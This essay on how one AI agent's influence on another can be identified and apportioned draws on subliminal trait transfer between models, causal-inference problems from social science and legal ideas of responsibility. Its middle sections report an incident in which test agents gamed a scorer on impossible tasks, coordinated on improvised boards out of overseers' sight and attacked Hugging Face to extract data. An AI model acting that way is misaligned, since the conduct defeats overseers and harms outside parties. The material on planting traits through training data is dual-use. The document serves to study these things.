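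The preference also depended on the system prompt. Before training, the model named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a model that preferred wolves, it named them 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training ("You are Qwen…"), but only 12.9% of the time with an empty prompt. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in both training and testing raised the rate from 50.4% to 74.4%. An agent that chose only the wording of this prompt would have had a large effect on the student's preference. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable channel.

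Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights of three models. But Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia-160M, a small research model, using plain gradient descent. Differences in tuning probably explain some of the disagreement. Small add-ons need higher learning rates than large ones, and training all the weights takes far more data. When both are adjusted, Qwen2.5-7B picks up the trait at every rank and under full training. Calling the transfer an artifact therefore looks too strong, though the evidence that it is fragile stands. Nief and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, where the effect has been strongest, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains models.

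The other dispute is whether the teacher and student must share starting weights. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. Tang and colleagues trained students on numbers from many kinds of teacher and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain among those students.

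| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo (a different family) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lowest shares are far above chance, so the effect does not require shared weights, though they make it much larger. The theorem is compatible with both findings because it gives conditions under which a student moves towards its teacher and does not rule out this happening in other ways.

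With soft labels, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and models with the same origin had no consistent advantage. But a teacher's probabilities can be raised for the word "bear" even where the text is unrelated to bears. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the comparison, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model. That kind of transfer is easier to explain than the number experiment, but a filter that checks only the text would also miss it.

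### Tracing a behaviour to its data

Training-data attribution tries to find out which examples made a model behave as it does. The most direct method is to remove some examples, train the model again and compare. This is too expensive to repeat for every example, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result without retraining. Suppose developers trained B on *n* examples, and let f be a measure of its behaviour, such as the probability that it pays an unapproved invoice. The contribution of an example *z* is approximately

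−(1/*n*) × (gradient of f) · H⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on *z*)

The last gradient shows how training on *z* pushed the weights. H contains the second derivatives of the average loss over all *n* examples, and its inverse accounts for the weights moving more easily in some directions than in others. The first gradient converts the resulting shift in the weights into a change in behaviour. Adding up the contributions of all the records A wrote gives an estimate of A's influence.

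Something similar can work on subliminal data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, gave teachers a preference by adding a steering vector. The average gradient on the teachers' numbers was correlated with that vector before any student had trained on them. Chen and colleagues improved the match by partly reversing the distortion from F, the same kind of correction as H⁻¹. But they chose the strength of the correction using the known answer, which an investigator would not have.

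For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion times a billion entries, so any practical method relies on rough approximations. The formula also assumes that removing an example would change the model only slightly and that the effects of different examples add up. If A wrote 10,000 careless records and 5,000 would have been enough to make B careless, removing any one of them would change almost nothing. The estimated contributions could then sum to nearly zero even though A's records caused all of B's carelessness.

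Finding the right data may still not explain the behaviour. Hadley and Gultepe point out that someone who correctly traced a love of owls to a file of numbers would not see what the numbers had to do with owls. Their evidence suggests that the link is largely accidental. They added random noise to a model's weights before using it as both teacher and student, which should have weakened any meaningful association between animals and numbers. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Meta's Llama.

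Hu and colleagues instead search for a system prompt that makes the data as probable as possible. In theory, no prompt fits better than the one the teacher had. Their method first finds a string of numbers that works as a prompt, then asks the model to put it into words and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered prompt named the teacher's favourite animal. The method also recovered the animal from data that had hardly changed the student, as with two Llama models. Finding A's preference in B's training data therefore does not prove that B has acquired the preference, let alone that the preference caused what B did.

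An investigator also needs to know who wrote the data. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) tested programs that identify which model produced a text. After another model had rewritten the text in a different style, a program that counted words identified the right source 29.0% of the time, and one based on a neural network did so 9.4% of the time. Telling machine text from human text remained easy. An investigator might therefore establish that some AI wrote the careless payment records but be unable to show that it was A. Rewriting can also add an influence of its own, as Gisler and colleagues' paraphrasing teachers did.

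A's influence is even harder to trace in other forms of training. When B writes the text and A supplies only probabilities, an attribution method that ranks documents will point to B's own text. If A graded B's attempts or set the learning rate, no document contains A's contribution. To trace it, developers would need records of A's grades and decisions as well as the data.

### The missing "B before the influence"

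Researchers can measure a message's influence by running the same model with and without it. For training, the comparison has to be between two models:

influence of A's training = R(B trained with A's contribution) − R(B trained without it)

where R is again the rate of the harmful behaviour in a given context. "Without it" could mean that the developers train on less data, or that they replace A's records with someone else's. Gisler and colleagues' figures for the dolphin insults show that the choice matters. About 52.5% of the answers from the dolphin-lover's student named dolphins. That is 20.7 points more than the model before any of this training, but 18.1 points more than a student trained by the neutral teacher. The second figure isolates the teacher's preference. The first gives the whole effect of the training, including what any teacher would have caused.

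The invoice case has the same ambiguity. If B's developers would otherwise have bought equally careless records from another supplier, B would have paid the invoice anyway. In that case, A had no influence relative to the model they would have built without A, but a great deal relative to a model trained on sound records.

How much of a trait a student model takes on depends on the student as well as the teacher. Tang and colleagues tested versions of Pythia-160M, saved at many points in its training, as both teachers and students. Some taught well but learned poorly, and others did the reverse. The amount that passed between two versions was roughly a teacher factor times a student factor, corrected for how near the versions were to each other. Doubling either factor doubles the result, so the formula gives no basis for assigning a particular share of it to the teacher. The student's factor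 may itself come from earlier training, perhaps by another model.

LoRA leaves the original weights intact and keeps the add-on separate, so researchers can switch it off and still have the model as it was before the training. Nief and colleagues switched the add-on on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and recovered most of the preference for cats and eagles. A natural way to describe this is as one model with and without an addition.

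That description fits less well when A's text is part of the data from which B first learned language. Developers can go back to an early version of B, but it may have no settled way of handling approvals and little ability to learn one. In Tang and colleagues' soft-label experiments, versions of Pythia saved after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps learned almost nothing from later versions that had strong preferences. If the developers start again without A's records, they get a second model that never became B. Someone could call it B as it would have been, or a different agent with the same name and job, and no test of its behaviour would settle which description is right.

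JoJo, the dictator's son, was already a child when his upbringing began, so it makes sense to ask what he would have become in another home. But if A's records helped to form B from the start, there may have been no B for A to corrupt. People can still ask what difference A's records made to which model the company ended up using, but "A changed B's goals" may be the wrong way to describe that difference. Whether goals that came from A can still be B's own is a separate question.

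### Passing on a goal by design or by accident

A teacher can transmit a goal without aiming to. The original experiment is a less clear case, because the owl-loving teacher was prompted to imbue its answers with its love of owls, though the prompt didn't mention a student. Gisler and colleagues told their teachers that their own views on the content were irrelevant, and the preferences came through anyway. Hadley and Gultepe's steered teachers had no instruction to express a preference. Blank and colleagues even steered teachers with random vectors that had no recognisable meaning. Their students learned these too, though it would be strange to say the teachers wanted them to.

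Someone other than the teacher model can also intend the influence. Tang and colleagues used one model to write documents presenting an animal as the one that people love most, trained a second model on them, and then had the second pass the preference to a third. The researchers intended every step, whatever the models were aiming at. An attacker could plant a trait the same way, and Hadley and Gultepe note that a subliminal effect could be either an accident or deliberate data poisoning.

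If A transmits a goal by design, in the functional sense used here, its conduct should depend on the effect it will have on B. Researchers could test this by giving A the same writing task under different descriptions of its purpose. If A's sample records skip approvals whether or not A has been told that a model will train on them, the omissions probably just reflect A's carelessness. If the records skip approvals only when A has been told this, and A changes its method when the first version fails to influence B, that is good evidence of an aim. Both the data and the B trained on them could look the same in either case.

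## Influence or shared disposition: agents that run on the same model

A developer can run thousands of agents on one model, and they will often behave alike because they have the same weights, and so the same dispositions, and tend to get similar tasks and meet the same obstacles. If agent A skips an approval check in the morning and agent B skips one in the afternoon, A may have influenced B, or both may have done what their model tends to do when a payment is nearly late. Knowing that A acted first doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because a cause that affects both agents can reach A first.

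Social scientists have the same problem with people. Friends behave alike, but they were often alike before they met, and they live in similar conditions. Two of their results explain why records of behaviour often don't show whether one person influenced another, and both apply to agents.

### Two copies and a deadline

Suppose A and B are now copies of the same payment model, and each pays the bills for a different building site. Every day, each receives one invoice that no manager has approved. A handles its invoice in the morning and B in the afternoon, and B can read A's log. After several hundred days, an auditor counts what they did.

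| What the copies did | Share of days |
|---|---|
| Both skipped the check | 41% |
| Only A skipped it | 9% |
| Only B skipped it | 9% |
| Neither skipped it | 41% |

B skipped the check on 82% of the days when A had skipped it (41 out of 50) and on 18% of the days when A had not (9 out of 50). A's lapses seem to make B's far more likely.

A may be influencing B. A may skip the check on a random half of the days, because of sampling, and B may read the log and usually do what A did. But the same table could arise if B never opened the log. Suppose head office is in a hurry on half of the days and tells both copies to pay quickly. On those days each copy skips the check with a probability of 90%, independently of the other, and on calm days with a probability of 10%. Both then skip it on 81% of the hurried days and 1% of the calm ones, or 41% of all days. The same calculation gives the table's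 other three rows.

Both explanations predict the same table, so another thousand days of the same record would not help the auditor choose between them. An engineer could test them by forcing A to check every invoice. B would then skip the check on only 18% of days if it had been copying A, but still on 50% if hurry was the cause. The auditor could also find out which days were hurried. If hurry explains everything, B skips the check on 90% of those days, whatever A did that morning.

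### The reflection problem

In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, the economist Manski (1993) asked when a researcher can infer from a population's behaviour that a group's average behaviour influences its members. He called this the reflection problem, and explained the name in a lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006). A person and his image in a mirror move at almost the same time. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell by watching them whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both. Manski calls the influence of a group's behaviour on its members an endogenous effect. When members behave alike because they have similar characteristics or surroundings, he calls this a correlated effect.

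The problem is at its worst when the members of a group are identical, as copies with the same task are. An earlier version of the paper, Manski (1991), contains a linear model that reduces in this case to

m = βm + c

Here m is the rate at which the group's members do something, β is the strength of the group's influence on each member, and c is the rate at which a member would do it if none of the others did. Solving for m gives m = c / (1 − β).

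Suppose that 90% of a large group of copies do something harmful. With β = 0 and c = 0.9, the copies don't influence each other, and each would do it 90% of the time on its own. With β = 0.8 and c = 0.18, a copy whose peers all behaved well would do it only 18% of the time, and the copies' influence on each other accounts for the rest. Both pairs of values give 90%, as do infinitely many others. An observer who sees only the 90% can't tell whether the model is disposed to do harm or to follow the crowd.

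Manski also proved that a researcher who doesn't know whose behaviour each person responds to cannot work it out from the behaviour alone. This part of the problem is easier with agents, because a complete transcript contains everything an agent read.

### Contagion and similarity

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, begin with the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? They imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, and list six reasons why Ian might say yes. Joey's example may have inspired him, or Joey may have infected him with a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling. The two may have become friends because both like jumping off bridges, or they may have met through a club for thrill-seekers or a shared love of roller coasters. Or both may be standing on a bridge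 that is falling down. Restraining Joey would tend to keep Ian from jumping only if Joey would otherwise inspire or infect him.

"Homophily" is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and "contagion" is influence that travels along those ties. Shalizi and Thomas show why the two are hard to tell apart. If Joey jumps off a bridge, that is evidence that he is a thrill-seeker. Because thrill-seekers befriend each other, it is also evidence that his friend Ian is one and will jump too. Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's later behaviour even if Joey has no influence on him. If researchers haven't measured the trait that brought the friends together, they can't isolate the influence by statistically adjusting the remaining data, unless they make strong assumptions about how the whole process works. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats shared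 surroundings, such as a falling bridge that makes both friends jump, as a separate source of the same confusion.

One remedy is to add a third agent that is just as similar to B as A is but has no influence on it. Shalizi and Thomas credit the idea to Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis. In the invoice example, this could be C, another copy at another site, whose log B cannot read. If head office's hurry explains the table, C's lapses will predict B's exactly as well as A's do, but if B copies A, and A and C each lapse at random, C's lapses will not predict B's at all. If B's lapses match A's more closely than they match C's, the difference is presumably due to influence.

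Conversely, people can mistake influence for disposition. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with two types of people, who mostly had ties to their own type. Everyone started with a random colour, and at each step one person usually copied a neighbour's colour. Although neither type preferred either colour, after 3,000 steps one colour had become visibly associated with one type, and the association could reverse within a single run. Similarly, if agents on one model talk mostly to each other, a habit they picked up by copying could look like a trait of the model.

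Agents are easier to study than Ian and Joey in one respect, because a developer can keep a language model's weights and context, whereas nobody can record everything that makes Ian a thrill-seeker. Researchers can therefore have access to traits in an agent that social scientists cannot measure in people, provided that the record is complete and someone can run the model again.

### The attack on Hugging Face

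In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how the agents came to do it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they state that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions is missing.

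The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Starting on July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them isolated from one another. A fault in the test made an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks impossible. Some agents, usually ones with an impossible task, found a place where they could leave messages for others. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could get a passing score on a task they couldn't solve.

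About 95% of the attacking agents ran on one research model, which OpenAI calls its "highly persistent internal model", or HPIM. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Nearly all the agents therefore had the same weights. They were also all taking the same test and reading each other's messages. Some formed teams with agents that had exactly the same task, which is literal homophily. Any of these factors could make 700 agents act alike.

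### Habits that came back after the messages had gone

Agents were already using a message board on June 26. OpenAI says it erased that board's messages on July 6, when it replaced the system that held them. The tests restarted on July 7, and by the evening of July 8 agents had set up two new boards about five hours apart. PHASEONE10841, the agent that founded the second and much busier board, did not know about the first. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been improvising such boards since at least May.

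This is the incident's best evidence for a shared disposition. The old messages could not have influenced agents that never saw them, and the two founders did not influence each other. But the disposition needed a trigger. Most of the agents that OpenAI started never took part in the board, and PHASEONE10841 first used it to ask for help after concluding that its task was impossible.

The disposition could still have come from other agents during training. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned boards in training from May onwards. If training rewarded runs in which an agent benefited from other agents' messages, it would have strengthened the disposition, and those messages would have helped shape the model's weights. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training produced the behaviour.

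The agents' mailboxes are a small example of both independent invention and copying. On July 9, one agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the main list of messages too crowded and created its own inbox. In its reasoning, it treated this as a new convention, so Wijk and colleagues believe that it invented the inbox independently. The next day, a third agent looked at an inbox that another agent had created about seven minutes earlier, decided to adopt the convention, and made its own. The list of folders alone would show only that several inboxes had appeared, but what the agents read and how they reasoned showed which inboxes were invented and which were copied.

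### How the attack spread

The idea of getting into Hugging Face spread through messages. On July 9, PHASEONE10841 asked the board whether anyone had access to a restricted dataset there, and some agents began to look for a way in. One of them found working access on July 10 and posted it at once. Early on July 11, the same agent found a way to extract data it was not supposed to see, and another agent confirmed that it worked. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues base the higher figure on 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and note that some may have taken part only briefly.

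The posts clearly had a causal influence. Few agents would have found the access on their own, and the attack grew soon after the discovery became known. But the posts may have given the agents new means without changing their goals. The agents already wanted a way around their impossible tasks, and they learned from a message that one might exist. That so many responded in the same way suggests a shared disposition. Still, an agent that arrived at 9 a.m. found both the discovery and hundreds of other agents working on it, and the timing doesn't show which of the two it was responding to.

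Some agents also gave orders. The most active organiser before the attack was a second agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841, from which it had received notes. While active, this successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and had fallen to about 5% by July 11, when others were directing the attack. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received an assignment from it, directly or through others. Wijk and colleagues warn that the percentages are uncertain because they combine two ways of counting assignments.

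These figures count against the idea of a single ringleader, at least for the attack itself, but they do not measure influence. One post about access probably changed more agents' behaviour than hundreds of assignments did, and an agent may receive an order to do what it was about to do anyway. It is also unclear why so many agents accepted orders from strangers. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in some situations. If that is the reason, the orders worked because the model was already disposed to obey them. The agents also often understood very terse messages at once, which Wijk and colleagues suggest may be because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

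### The reasons the agents gave

Manski distinguishes three sources of evidence about social influence: experiments that assign people to groups at random, records of behaviour, and people's own explanations of why they act. For the third kind, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on July 11, and tag the motives each one expressed. They could tag the same agent with several motives.

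| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

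When the tagging agents had to pick one main motive, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60 of the 100 joiners and finding solutions or records for about 30. Most of the joiners seem to have been pursuing the goal their own task had given them. Only a quarter mentioned an assignment, and about a fifth mentioned helping others. This favours a shared disposition in a shared situation as the explanation for their joining.

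The evidence favours shared disposition less than the table suggests, because the agents' interest in the scorer may have spread between them. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a solution that broke the rules, but OpenAI used no such scorer. The agents got this belief from the published paper on ExploitGym, but they also passed it on to each other, and PHASEONE10841 included it in what it told its successor. The 97 could all have got it from the paper, or some could have got it from other agents. If an agent got it from another agent, its motive looks like its own but rests on a false report, as B's payment did in the first invoice case.

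The 25 also doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the effect of the assignments. Some of those agents would have joined without an assignment, and other agents may have joined because of an order they did not mention. An agent's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. For example, the agents in Jeong and colleagues' experiments had no good reason to cite the argument that changed how they did unrelated work. An agent that joined because hundreds of others had done so could likewise write only about the scorer.

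The tagging also has weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, was one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and worry that it exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They did not have time to check the tags in detail and cannot rule out that Sol deliberately misled them. The gap between 97 and 25 is large enough to remain despite many random errors, but not if Sol consistently took agents' stated reasons at face value.

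### One agent at a time

Individual transcripts reveal more than the totals, though each is only one case. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The impossible task is part of the shared situation, and its peers' behavior is an influence. The agent gave both reasons together, and its words don't show whether either would have been enough alone.

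The clearest case of pressure was over a risky experiment related to the test's scoring, not over joining the attack. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had little left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds", and asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the time it had left, but that "continuity and fairness says go", and decided to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues pieced the other agent's message together from two parts and are not fully sure of it. They also did not confirm that the experiment took place.

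If the reconstruction is right, this is good evidence of motivational influence. KAM1196A wanted to delay, received a message that appealed to fairness and the good of the group, and changed its decision, using the message's terms. But it had already reasoned before the pressure that it should obey the collective, and an agent with no regard for the group or its promises would have had no reason to give way. The message strengthened one of its inclinations against another, as A's four messages did in the pressure version of the invoice case.

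Messages could also restrain an agent. One agent was considering emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea, replying that it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped it. Both were already involved in unauthorised work, so neither the disposition nor the influence tended only towards harm.

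One agent declined to join the attack because it judged that another agent was doing something malicious and that it should stay away. Finding the board therefore did not make joining inevitable. The refusal is weak evidence about disposition, however, because Wijk and colleagues do not report which model this agent ran on. Even if the model was HPIM, the agent's different choice could have come from context or sampling, as the difference between Doug and Mira did. Refusals were rare. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but this seldom limited what they did.

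### The comparisons that would separate the two

Elwert and Christakis's remedy requires agents that resemble the attackers but had no contact with them. The natural candidates are agents that had the same impossible tasks but never found the board, and Wijk and colleagues' analysis covers only agents that took part in it. Adding the missing group would help, but agents found the board by looking for ways around their tasks, and those that never found it may have been less inclined to look. Shalizi and Thomas's problem would then remain, because the same trait could have led agents both to find the board and to attack.

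Choosing at random which agents could see the board would remove that difficulty. An experimenter would also have to separate the effect of the information on the board from the effect of the crowd. One group of agents could get only the news that Hugging Face was accessible, a second could get the news together with hundreds of messages from agents already taking part, and a third could get neither. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of the crowd. The experimenter would do this in a simulated copy of the system, where nobody could get hurt.

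Something close to an intervention happened by accident. At around 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, probably because an outside process had ended them. All eleven agents that Sol had classified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day. This is a little like restraining Joey. If the remaining agents had been following the coordinators, they should have lost interest. Activity fell sharply, but many ordinary participants were gone too, and the remaining agents had their own reason to stop, since the attack had turned up nothing useful about the scorer. Comparing each remaining agent's activity before and after 1:30 would remove the effect of having fewer agents, but not the effect of the attack's lack of results.

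As with Mira, the most direct test would be to rerun individual agents with some of the messages removed. That requires HPIM itself, which Wijk and colleagues could not query. OpenAI says that after the incident it deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

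## Whether an outcome can be divided into shares

Suppose engineers could rerun B as often as they liked, with and without A's messages, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not do. Suppose they could also swap B for a version with better habits. They would then know what difference each cause makes to the payment. They still might not be able to say how much of the loss comes from A and how much from B, because whether the loss can be divided depends on how the two causes combine.

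### When either cause would have been enough

Courts in the English-speaking legal tradition first ask whether the victim would have suffered the harm if the defendant had not acted as they did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in both criminal law and tort law, the law of civil wrongs. In the pressure version of the invoice case, A's messages and B's weakness both pass the test, because the payment would not have happened without either of them.

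Now suppose that A's pressure would have made even a careful agent pay, and that B was so careless that it would have paid without any pressure. B would still have paid if A had kept quiet, or if B had been careful but A had pressured it. Neither A's pressure nor B's carelessness passes the test, so the payment seems to have no cause.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) writes the two situations as equations about a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes, M be 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and F be 1 if the forest burns. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, F = min(L, M). If either is enough, F = max(L, M). When all three events happen, an observer sees the same thing in both situations, which differ only in whether the forest would have burned with just one of the two causes.

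When each of two culpable people did enough to cause a harm alone, Anglo-American courts hold both liable. But when two people each had a duty to prevent a harm, and either one's failure was enough to let it happen, the courts usually hold neither liable. B's conduct can be described as an act, sending the money, or as an omission, failing to check for approval. A lawyer for the company that built B would presumably emphasize the omission to argue that the company isn't liable.

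Whether anyone is responsible can also depend on the order in which the agents act. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two factories that each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, when 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. A factory counts as responsible only if it could have kept the fish alive whatever the other did. If both decide at once and both dump their pollutant, neither is responsible. If they decide in turn and the first holds back, the second is responsible if it dumps its pollutant knowing that it could save the fish. If the first dumps, the fish die whatever the second does, and again nobody is responsible. The paper then holds the first factory indirectly responsible, because by holding back it could have ensured that someone would be responsible if the fish died. A acts before B, so it would be in the first factory's position.

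Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no test with a degree of responsibility, 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. If someone wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one supporter's vote is decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. After a win by 6 to 5, each supporter has a degree of 1. For the invoice, A's pressure and B's carelessness each have a degree of 1/2 if either was enough, and 1 if the payment needed both. These degrees distinguish the two situations, but they are not shares because they need not add up to a fixed total.

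### Four chances of a wrongful payment

Because a language model picks its words partly at random, causes usually change the chance that it will do something without guaranteeing it. An engineer can estimate B's chance of paying an unapproved invoice under four conditions, using the careless B and a careful version of the same model that developers trained on sound records. Here are two invented sets of results.

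| Condition | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Careful B, no pressure | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Careful B, pressure from A | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Careless B, no pressure | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Careless B, pressure from A | 0.81 | 0.81 |

In case one, pressure adds 0.30 to the chance of payment whether B is careful or careless, and carelessness adds 0.50 with or without pressure. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.80. Over 100 such invoices, stopping the pressure would prevent 30 wrongful payments and retraining B would prevent 50, whichever the firm did first. We can therefore attribute 0.30 of the rise to A's pressure and 0.50 to B's carelessness.

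In case two, pressure alone adds 0.10 and carelessness alone adds 0.02. That leaves most of the rise unexplained:

interaction = 0.81 − 0.11 − 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.68

A careful B mostly resists pressure to hurry, and a careless B mostly behaves well without that pressure. B is dangerous only when it is both careless and hurried, and this combination accounts for 85% of the rise.

Real models can behave like case two. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, replacing divided peers with unanimously wrong ones raised the rate of abandoned answers by 7.9 percentage points for Gemma and 91.4 for Qwen. The interaction is the difference between these increases, 83.5 points. Almost none of the gap between Gemma with divided peers and Qwen with unanimously wrong ones comes from the peers alone or the model alone.

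Even in case one, the shares describe a rate and not any particular payment. Suppose the engineer runs the careless B on one invoice 100 times, under pressure, and it pays 81 times. Perhaps pressure causes the payment on some runs and carelessness on others, so that 30 of the payments needed the pressure, 50 needed the carelessness, and one would have happened anyway. Or perhaps B's inclination to pay varies by luck from run to run, and each cause reduces the luck needed for a payment, carelessness more than pressure. Then one payment would have happened anyway, 30 would have happened with either cause alone, 20 needed only carelessness, and 30 needed both.

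Both accounts fit all four chances in case one. More runs would not help the engineer choose between them, because each run takes place under only one condition. The engineer could reuse the same random numbers under every condition, but two sampling programs can turn the same random numbers into different words even if each word has the same chance in both programs.

The sums in case one also depend on measuring chance as probability. A language model computes its probabilities from scores that behave like log odds. On that scale, effects of this size would add up to a 98% chance of payment, so 81% would look as though the two causes partly cancelled out. For the client, probability is the right scale because expected losses are proportional to it. With 10,000 dollars at stake, pressure adds 3,000 dollars to the expected loss and carelessness adds 5,000, for a total of 8,000. An engineer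 studying how B reaches its decisions might reasonably use the log-odds scale and get a different division.

### Why interacting causes have no natural shares

The best-known argument against dividing an effect like the one in case two comes from genetics. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 1974) argues that when causes such as genes and environment interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to give each of them a quantity of the result. If two men each lay bricks for a wall, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But if one man lays all the bricks and the other only prepares the mortar, comparing the amounts of brick and mortar doesn't show who contributed more. Lewontin had no objection to asking which of two alternative causes was at work, as when an investigator asks whether A lied about the approval or B never asked.

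*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, reprinted from 1988) starts with a question that has an answer, whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. A physicist can calculate the gravitational force from one law and the electrical force from another. Both forces have the same units, each has its value whether or not the other is present, and they add up to the total force. The height of a corn plant is different, because genes without any environment produce no height.

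A's pressure in case two is like the genes. It adds 0.10 if B is careful and 0.78 if B is careless, so its effect can't be stated without specifying which B receives it. The pressure in case one comes closer to gravity, since it adds 0.30 with both versions of B. But the engineer tested only two versions, and a third might react differently.

Researchers often try to avoid the problem by dividing variation instead, using analysis of variance to estimate how far differences in each cause account for the differences between cases. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which cases are in the population. The numbers from case two show how much this can matter. Suppose a company runs many copies of B, some careful and some careless, and A pressures some of them without regard to which are careless. The table divides the variation in their chances of making a wrongful payment.

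| Careless agents | Agents under pressure | Due to pressure | Due to carelessness | Due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| 90% | 50% | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| 50% | 90% | 14% | 78% | 8% |

The share due to pressure ranges from 14% to 85%, even though the agents respond to pressure in exactly the same way throughout. It is also a mistake to use these shares to predict what a repair would achieve, and that mistake is what prompted Lewontin to write. Where 90% of the agents are careless, carelessness accounts for only 8% of the variation, yet making a careless agent careful would cut its chance of paying under pressure from 0.81 to 0.11.

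Northcott supports this critique, arguing that analysis of variance is ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes. Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction instead, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The four chances in case two are a small norm of reaction. An engineer who has them can predict what any repair would do without dividing the outcome into shares.

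### Averaging over every order of counting

Sometimes people need a division anyway, for example because two insurers have agreed to split a bill. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 in the theory of games. It adds the causes one at a time, records how much each one changes the result, and averages over every possible order. Case two has two orders:

| Order of counting | A's pressure | B's carelessness |
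|---|---|---|
| Pressure, then carelessness | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Carelessness, then pressure | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The averages add up to 0.80, so nothing goes unassigned. In case one, both orders give 0.30 and 0.50, and so does the average.

With two causes, averaging gives each one its separate effect plus half the interaction. For A, that is 0.10 + 0.34 = 0.44. The halves are equal because the method treats both orders as equally good. Nothing about A or B requires this, and someone might have a reason to prefer one order. B's carelessness was already there when A wrote its messages, which favours counting it first and giving A 0.78. Similarly, courts hold a defendant who injures someone with an unusually thin skull liable for the whole injury, because the weakness existed before the act. B is not the victim here, so the rule does not strictly apply. On the other hand,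 a company that sells payment agents should expect someone to pressure them. That favours counting the pressure first, in which case B's carelessness adds 0.70.

The result also depends on what counts as a separate cause. Suppose A's pressure consisted of two messages, and neither had any effect without the other. If the engineer enters them as two causes, each message gets 0.277 and B's carelessness gets 0.247. A's total rises from 0.44 to 0.55, although A did nothing different. This is especially awkward for AI agents, because it is often unclear where one ends and another begins.

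Another weakness is that very different situations can produce the same shares. Two causes of a payment each get half, whether both were needed or either would have been enough. An insurer who knew only the shares could not tell whether correcting just one cause would have prevented the payment or made no difference.

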